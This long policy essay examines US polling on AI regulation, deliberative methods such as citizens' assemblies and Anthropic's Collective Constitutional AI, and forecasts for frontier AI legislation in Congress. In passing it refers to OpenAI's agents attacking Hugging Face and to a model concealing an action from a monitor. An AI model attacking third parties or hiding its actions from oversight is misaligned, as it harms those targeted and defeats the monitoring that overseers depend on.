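Slowing down could probably beat any other position in a head-to-head vote. If people are lined up from those who want to stop to those who want to speed up, the person in the middle is among the 47% who want this, because 30% stand on one side and at most 23% on the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. But "slow down" could mean Anthropic's six-week delay or a ten-year wait, and legislators can't tell from these polls which one people had in mind.

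The answers about China are harder to interpret. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal points out that it is unclear how people would rank the two. AP-NORC's respondents were less concerned about China. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Fox did make respondents choose, and they chose caution by four to one. But its question made caution attractive by mentioning the risks it would reduce and none of its drawbacks. A pollster who first told voters that delay might leave China with better cyberweapons could get a closer result.

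### Opinions that may not last

People will answer questions about things they have never considered. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. AI is far more familiar than a fictitious law, but familiarity can mislead people too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a survey of 5,154 adults that summer, concluded that using AI seems to increase people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

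Support can also be widespread but weak. In September 2012, about 60% of California voters favoured a ballot measure to require labels on genetically modified food, though few had thought much about the subject before. Food and seed companies then spent about $46 million on a campaign that focused on the cost to shoppers, and the measure lost in November with 48.6% of the vote. Opinion on AI may be firmer because AI became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but most voters have not yet heard a well-funded campaign against a particular AI safety bill.

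The 86% who want independent safety standards could be counted as supporters of almost any bill now before Congress. The question did not specify whether the government or a private body should test models, what chance of a catastrophe the standards should allow, or whether officials could block a model that failed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also found that in June, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That result helps sponsors of the kill switch bill, but it doesn't settle whether a cabinet secretary should be able to use the switch because a model concealed one action from a monitor.

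There is even less agreement about who should be in charge. Fox's pollsters found no consensus on who should regulate AI, and few of AP-NORC's respondents thought either party handled the issue better. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey most often wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations to determine how advanced AI develops, with companies fourth. An earlier survey, cited in Rose's *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), found that people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry. Rose, who used to work on governance at Meta, concludes that Americans want action but doubt that existing institutions can provide it. This doubt is a problem for every proposal in Congress, because even trusted experts can't block a model unless a government gives them the power.

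More specific poll questions give legislators clearer guidance. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) at the University of Maryland asked about an international treaty to prohibit AI weapons that can fire without a direct human command. Nationally, 79% were in favour, including 81% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. A member of Congress could act on that without guessing what people meant by "guardrails". But a question about the acceptable risk from a frontier model would take much longer to explain than one about weapons, and few people want to be taught probability during a phone survey.

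### Learning before judging

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give people time and information before asking for their judgment. In a citizens' assembly, organizers select perhaps 100 people at random, adjusting the selection so the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Over several weekends, members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations.

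Ireland used this method for abortion, which its politicians had avoided for decades. An assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017. It recommended much more liberal laws than most politicians had expected. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in a referendum.

Deliberative polls are usually shorter, and they measure what each person thinks instead of asking the group for a joint recommendation. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, developed the method in the late 1980s. A random sample answers a questionnaire. Many of them then meet for a weekend, read a briefing that advocates on different sides have checked, and question experts. They then answer the same questions again, so the organizers can see how their answers changed.

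Some of the best evidence that deliberative polling can affect policy comes from Texas. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies held deliberative polls because state regulators required them to consult their customers about future supply. Each company surveyed a random sample of customers and gathered about 200 people for a weekend to consider coal, gas, wind and solar power, and ways of using less electricity. Groups representing consumers, environmentalists and industry reviewed the briefing materials, and regulators answered questions in person.

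On average, the share of customers willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies added renewable power to their plans, and in 1999 the state passed a law requiring 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years. The polls were not the only reason, since wind power was also getting cheaper and had influential supporters. People who said they would pay more might also not have done so. But officials learned that opinion moved a long way once people knew the costs, which ordinary polls had missed.

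Learning more about AI might make people more cautious or less. Someone who wanted to stop all development might relax after hearing how testing works, and someone who had never worried might be alarmed by the events of 2026. A legislature would want to know about either change before writing a statute meant to last.

### What Anthropic and Meta asked the public

AI companies have tried versions of these methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. A survey company recruited people to match the adult population by age, sex, income and region, though the organizers screened out those who knew little about AI. Participants voted on short statements, for example that the AI should be honest, and could add their own. They produced about 1,100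 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

The organizers kept the statements that had support across groups with different opinions, removed duplicates and reworded the rest slightly. Anthropic then trained a research model on the result. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's own. Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, writes in the Noema essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in some areas the model gave less biased answers than one trained on the company's principles.

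The experiment changed one real decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. But the experiment doesn't show how learning affects opinions, because participants received no briefing, did not talk to each other, and voted only once. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team wrote with help from some outside experts and the model itself. Landemore criticizes the company for leaving out the public that time.

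Meta's Community Forums are closer to deliberative polls, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run them. The first, in 2022, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, considered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data. Rose, who worked on the program at Meta, says it has since grown to involve several companies.

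### How much power a panel has

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power an organization has handed over. They based it partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the machine in stages. The examples below apply the scale to an imaginary company deciding how much risk a model may pose when released.

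| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company sets the limit alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel recommends a limit, and the company uses the advice as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a decision that applies by default | The panel's limit applies unless the company rejects it under rules set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The limit applies as long as it is lawful and technically possible |
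| L4 | Starts automatically | A new panel meets whenever a model reaches a certain capability |
| L5 | Also decides how such decisions are made | Public bodies decide when panels meet and what powers they have |

Collective Constitutional AI and the Community Forums are at L1 because Anthropic and Meta were free to ignore what people said. Anthropic could have reached L2 by announcing in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them.

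Giving a process more power does not always make it more democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4 for those cases, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The framework therefore also covers the quality of a process, including whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organization can bind itself to the result, and whether outsiders trust the process. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a poor process more power could commit an organization to a bad decision.

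Public consultation can have a large effect even when decision-makers are free to ignore it. Electricity companies in Texas could reject their customers' advice, but the polls that gathered it seem to have influenced state policy anyway. Conversely, a promise to give the public more power does little to guarantee influence if the person making it can take it back. In 2019 President Macron promised that the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation, but he later rejected some and weakened others.

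### A worldwide consultation run by AI companies

Landemore wants to use AI companies' reach. OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta have comparable numbers. No government has ever been able to hold a two-way conversation with so many people at once.

In the plan's first stage, chatbots would ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Models from several companies would turn the answers into a draft within months, showing where regions disagreed. In the second stage, people would discuss and revise the draft online. In the third, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly would approve, change or replace the text. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but has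 gained influence over decades.

The first stage is technically plausible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a week. But Landemore accepts that a document based on the views of a possibly unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. The models may also distort what people tell them. The Economist compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average person's, and sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society. Outsiders would find it hard to see how a model turned millions of answers into a draft, and a few companies would control all the models. Using several models might expose some disagreements, and the slower human stages are meant to correct the remaining problems.

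On legitimacy, Landemore mainly replies that many respected constitutions began by excluding women, and later generations corrected them. This offers limited reassurance, because American women waited 131 years after the Constitution took effect for a nationwide right to vote. A chatbot consultation would also miss many of the people who dislike AI most, because they don't use it. The first draft would therefore probably be too favourable to the companies that collected the responses.

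### Who sets the question, and who gave the panel authority?

A company that convenes a panel also decides what to ask it. Meta asked how chatbots should treat their users, and Anthropic asked what rules a chatbot should follow. Neither asked whether it should build a more powerful model next year, which many people worried about AI would ask first. A company can then describe its product as democratic because the public decided some of how it behaves.

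Independent organizers, briefings approved by critics, and a right for participants to add questions can all reduce this problem. A public body could also set the question and make the company pay, roughly as Texas did. Landemore's third stage also depends on governments, since only they can give an assembly official standing and commit themselves to act on its results.

Panels also have no mandate, since nobody elected their members and voters can't remove them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that it would be wrong to expect citizens outside a panel to defer to it, because they have not heard the same evidence or had the same discussions. This objection is strong against a panel with the final say, but much weaker against one that advises elected officials or prepares a referendum, as in Ireland. The people who now decide how much risk a frontier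 model may pose, mostly company executives, have no mandate either.

Random selection at least gives everyone a similar chance of taking part. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes using citizen panels for medium-risk AI and letting representatives of affected groups veto high-risk uses. The paper concedes that it is unclear how to identify those representatives or show that they are legitimate.

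Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, doubts that more participation is the right goal. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that many decisions about AI do not need public authorization, and that the rest are already the responsibility of legislatures, courts and agencies. Extra participation takes time and money, which some people can spare much more easily than others. Participants may overlook moral problems that a careful official would notice. Participation also does not necessarily cure injustice, since most participants could approve a system that treats a minority unfairly. Himmelreich would rather make existing institutions more democratic, especially the agencies that carry out the law.

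Ovadya and colleagues partly answer the first point by arguing that the case for public control is strongest when a decision affects third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The acceptable chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic clearly meets these conditions, while a chatbot's tone mostly doesn't. They also argue that companies have information governments lack and can act sooner, so democratic control shouldn't depend entirely on "the slowest-moving actor".

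Himmelreich is probably right about most design choices, but existing institutions have not yet decided how much risk a frontier model may pose. A panel could help them decide without replacing them. Suppose Congress told a regulator to prevent "unreasonable" risks and left it to set the numerical limit. Before drafting the rule, the regulator could bring together a few hundred randomly chosen people and ask how many months they would wait for a useful model in return for a given reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. It could then publish their answers with the draft and explain any departure from them. A weekend like those in Texas would take a few months to organize, well within the 16 months or more the rule would need anyway. The regulator would not have to repeat it for every model, because people's views about acceptable risk should change much more slowly than the models.

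## How is Congress likely to respond?

Congress must create a regulator before that regulator can ask a panel of citizens where to set a limit. Congress has not yet passed a law that requires frontier developers to test a model, report an incident or wait for permission. The next Congress, the 120th, meets on January 3, 2027 and lasts two years. The author thinks it is slightly more likely than not to end without such a law, mainly because President Trump can veto one.

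### The record so far

Congress has regulated one harmful use of AI. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Websites have 48 hours to remove an image after a victim complains. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in the Senate eleven months before Trump signed it. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

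That success is a poor guide to frontier legislation. Teenage victims could tell members what had happened to them, the president's wife campaigned for the bill, and no developer had to change how it builds models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, led a broader effort, holding nine forums on AI in late 2023 and publishing a roadmap with three colleagues the following May, but it led to no law on frontier models.

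House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026. One would have required developers of advanced AI to disclose their practices, report incidents and hire outside auditors. None had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On September 16, the House passed a bill on whether data centers should pay the full cost of the new power they need. Members seem to find it easier to vote on electricity costs, which their constituents see every month, than on the risk of a catastrophe.

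Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their testing bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said the same day that he saw no proposal close to a vote. According to Roll Call, several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote.

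By September 16, Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, also found lawmakers "all over the map", even within their own parties. A new Congress will have more time but may be just as divided.

### How preemption disappeared from the leading bills

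The longest dispute in Congress has been over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's main budget bill. Supporters argued that developers could not follow fifty sets of rules and stay ahead of China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it only after a compromise collapsed and the ban was clearly going to lose.

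Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Negotiators left the language out, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI laws than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

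An executive order can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC, which has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the executive order, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). That is broadly right, although an agency can override state law where Congress has authorized it to. Companies that want one national rule therefore still need Congress to act.

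The draft Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 was much narrower than the 2025 ban. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one. His group paid for advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

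Trahan could fairly answer that the draft would have given people in the other 47 states protections they lacked. But states had written all the binding American rules on frontier safety. If a new danger had appeared during the three years, only Congress could have written a rule for developers.

In September, Senate negotiators were also planning to override state laws. By December, none of the three leading frontier bills (FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR) would have overridden them, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

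Part of the change is in who wrote the bills. Four of the five members leading them are Democrats, and Obernolte has not joined Trahan's new version. Democrats will control both chambers in January and no longer need to offer preemption to get a bill through committee. There is little sign that Republicans or the companies have stopped wanting preemption.

In the author's judgment, preemption will return once Democrats need Republican votes in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objects to overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, which leaves room for a deal. She made one with a House Republican in 2024, proposing a bill that would have replaced most state privacy laws in return for strong federal rights. House leaders opposed it and it died. A deal on AI would probably override only state laws on catastrophic risk and leave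 privacy, children's safety and employment to the states.

### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats have won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, with two Louisiana runoffs due on December 12 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). No party has won more since 1990. Democratic leaders could lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, said that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). With a larger majority, Democrats who are close to the industry, or who would accept nothing short of a moratorium, will find it harder to hold up a bill.

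Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). The Democratic total includes two independents who vote with them.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
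| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 173 |

These numbers assume that everyone votes and that Democrats stay united. The Louisiana runoffs could reduce the last figure to 28.

A bill with enough support to override a veto would already have more than the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, so the filibuster matters only if Trump is willing to let the bill become law. Abolishing it, an option Dorf (2026) mentions in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*, would not help Democrats enact a bill that he vetoes. Supporters would need four Republican senators if Trump accepts the bill and eleven if he vetoes it.

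Trump has sounded firmly opposed. *The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" in September, and that after the election he repeatedly hinted he would obstruct Democrats' plans in general. His administration has been less consistent. It took Fable 5 off the market, reviews unreleased models, and signed an accord with the companies that mentions future laws.

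Trump can also let a bill become law without signing it. This happens if he does nothing in the ten days he has to decide, as long as Congress is in session. Dorf notes that Trump let a bipartisan housing bill become law this way in 2026. He could do the same with an AI bill to avoid either endorsing regulation or vetoing something most voters want.

Congress has overridden only about 7% of regular vetoes since 1789, and only one of the ten that Trump issued in his first term. Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats* quotes Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, who said Trump was at "sort of his weakest point of either of his two terms" and thought coalitions to override him were no longer inconceivable. But a quarter of Republican senators would have to care enough about AI to defy him on the same bill.

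### Senators, committees and campaign money

John Thune of South Dakota, the outgoing Republican majority leader, is more open to legislation than Trump is. "Guardrails there make sense to me," he said of frontier models (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and let the company challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

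In the same week that Trump denied any need for new law, the Senate's Republican leader was discussing a power to block. This is the best evidence that four Republican senators could vote for a bill. It is not conclusive, because the senators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government would have and who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. By the end of the month the talks had stalled.

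The election has also broken up the group. Klobuchar won the Minnesota governor's race and will leave the Senate in January, so Republicans will lose the Democrat they had negotiated with most closely. Democrats elected Schumer majority leader by 38 votes to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), so he will decide which bills reach the Senate floor. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, probably to Cantwell. He cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

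Cantwell was not part of the talks. She told the Senate in September that the country needed "strong federal standards" with "independent testing and real safeguards". Her committee will probably approve a stronger bill than Cruz's would have, but one that is harder for Republicans to support.

Hawley may be more useful to Democrats than his small number of allies suggests. His bill with Blumenthal would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. He told Roll Call he was glad the administration was doing some of this testing informally, and that he would "like to put a little more process around it". A Republican can use that argument to vote for a law without criticizing Trump. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the kill switch bill, similarly argued in December that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

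The bills also give different congressional committees a claim to the subject, because they put different departments in charge. The three leading bills would give the job to the Commerce Department, Hawley and Blumenthal's to Energy, and Moran and Lieu's to Homeland Security. The judiciary committees would normally want a say in new liability rules. Committee chairs rarely give up a subject willingly, so Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, would probably have to combine the bills themselves.

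House Democrats will focus first on health care and ending the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). But AI is becoming a higher priority. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described the party's growing interest on December 4.

Members will also be thinking about campaign money. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. Public First, which Carson helped found, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, judged after the midterms that the industry's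 groups had done poorly and the safety groups well, but that AI had not decided many races. Members may therefore fear the industry's money less than they did a year ago, though that could change, because Transformer expects spending on AI in the 2028 elections to far exceed what the groups spent in 2026.

### Four routes

A stand-alone bill would allow more public debate than any other route, because committees would hold hearings and members would vote on AI regulation alone. It would also give opponents the most chances to stop it. The present Congress has less than four weeks left, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so a stand-alone law before January 3 is very unlikely. A serious attempt would start with hearings in early 2027.

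Congress could pass AI legislation as part of the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because it has passed every year for more than six decades. The bill for fiscal year 2021 contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinated federal research and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to the AI act, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The AI act became law despite the veto because it was part of a bill Republicans were not prepared to lose.

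Negotiators drop additions that threaten a larger bill's passage, as they did with preemption in 2025. They would accept a testing program more readily than licensing. They also settle much of the final text in private, shortly before the vote. A frontier AI law passed this way would have Congress's authority, but the public would have had little time to read it beforehand.

**Spending bills.** An aircraft safety law passed after the 737 MAX crashes partly because Congress included it in a large spending package in December 2020. Democrats could attach a frontier AI bill to a spending package too, or refuse to fund the administration's priorities until it accepted such a bill. Refusing would risk a government shutdown, a risk Democrats would more likely take over health care. Smaller steps are more plausible. Congress could give CAISI the budget that the Institute for Progress recommends,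 or bar the Justice Department from spending money on suing states over their AI laws. Neither step would impose duties on developers, but a larger budget would let CAISI test more models.

The safest prediction about the next Congress is that its committees will investigate AI, because they can do so without the president's agreement. After the election, the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. CBS News' *What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like* also predicted investigations and "maybe some bipartisanship". Investigations have already begun in the Republican Congress. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China, which he said he had not known about.

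Committees could ask for the administration's unpublished testing framework, a list of the models it has held back, and OpenAI's records from the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Companies usually comply with subpoenas, but the White House may not. The House needed two years to obtain testimony from Don McGahn, a White House counsel in Trump's first term. Senate Democrats will also be able to apply pressure by refusing to confirm the president's nominees.

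Hearings could give the public much of the information it now lacks, but they can't stop a release. Adrienne Ramsay, a former congressional and federal budget official, told Stevenson that Democrats would have "a strong defensive hand" against the president's agenda but only modest power to pass their own.

### Four outcomes

Most published forecasts don't give numerical probabilities. Transformer wrote after the midterms that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Hashim and colleagues wrote that one Republican backer for the SAFE AI Act "does not equal passage" but was a start. The probabilities below are the author's own judgments and cover the period until January 3, 2029. "Statute" means a federal law that puts new duties on frontier developers because of catastrophic risks.

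The author puts the chance that Congress sends Trump such a bill at 65%. If it does, the chance that he signs it or lets it become law is also about 65%. That may seem high for a president who calls the issue a hoax. But the bill would already have at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and Republicans seldom give a bill those votes if they are sure that Trump will veto it. It might also be part of a defense bill he wanted. If he did veto it, the chance of an override would be about 15%. The chance of a statute is then

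0.65 × (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.15) ≈ 0.46

The chance of a statute depends heavily on whether Trump would accept a bill. A 30% chance that he accepts one would lower the chance of a statute to about 26%, and a 90% chance would raise it to about 59%.

| Strongest measure enacted by January 2029 | Author's estimate | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| No statute | 55% | Nothing |
| Transparency and testing only | 20% | Democrats accept a weaker bill to win Republican votes |
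| A power to block | 20% | Republicans return to the terms Thune was discussing, and Trump accepts them or loses an override |
| Licensing or a pause | 5% | Probably a serious accident |

Congress's record makes **no statute** the default expectation, and the White House accord strengthens it. If the six companies hire auditors and set up board committees on schedule, opponents of a law can say that voluntary commitments are working. State laws and the administration's informal reviews also make a federal statute seem less urgent. But another incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack would make inaction hard to defend, and Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters are asking for. If Cantwell's committee approves a bill before the summer of 2027 with several Republican votes, that would be a good reason to lower the 55% estimate.

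**Transparency and testing only.** Congress might pass a law similar to OpenAI's blueprint, requiring tests and incident reports but giving the government no power to stop a release. Such a law would fit easily into a defense bill. California's governor vetoed the stronger of two AI bills and signed the weaker one, which also supports this prediction.

The main difficulty is what to do about state laws. Companies would want Congress to override them in return for accepting federal tests, while Democrats have little reason to replace state laws with a federal law that may be no stronger. If Congress left state laws alone, companies would have less reason to help pass the bill.

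**A power to block** seems as likely as the weaker outcome, because every serious proposal in Congress now includes it, from the three leading bills to the terms Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing. Amodei also supports it. Trump may find this power easier to accept than other regulation, because his commerce secretary would hold it for the rest of his term. But Democrats may be reluctant to give it to an official he can dismiss, especially after the dispute over Fable 5. The compromise might be a short-lived order followed by a court hearing.

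Congress took quick action of this kind in 2024, when it needed only seven weeks to pass a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The House first passed it as a separate bill by 352 to 65, and leaders then attached it to a package of foreign aid. But in January 2025 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he kept extending that order for a year until a sale went through. A law that merely allowed the commerce secretary to block a dangerous model could also go unused.

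More than 290 House votes for a frontier bill would be the clearest sign that this outcome had become more likely. The House would then have enough votes to override a veto, which might persuade Trump not to issue one.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That gives licensing a slightly better chance than such a strict option would otherwise have. Still, many Republicans who might accept an emergency power would object to a system that keeps a product off the market if officials don't respond.

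A pause is even less likely. Mike Johnson has said that "we cannot have a moratorium" because the country would lose its edge over China, and many Democrats are also reluctant to stop development. Congress would probably support a pause only after an accident that killed people or did very large damage, and only with some agreement with China. It might then give the executive broad emergency powers within weeks, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis.

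If a statute passes without such an accident, the author thinks it will most likely be in December 2027, because Congress usually finishes its defense bill that month. That would be 17 months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, the same delay as between the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the Oil Pollution Act. The next good opportunity would come a year later, in the weeks after the 2028 election. A bill not ready by then would lapse on January 3, 2029, and its sponsors would have to start again in a new Congress, with a new president taking office 17 days later.
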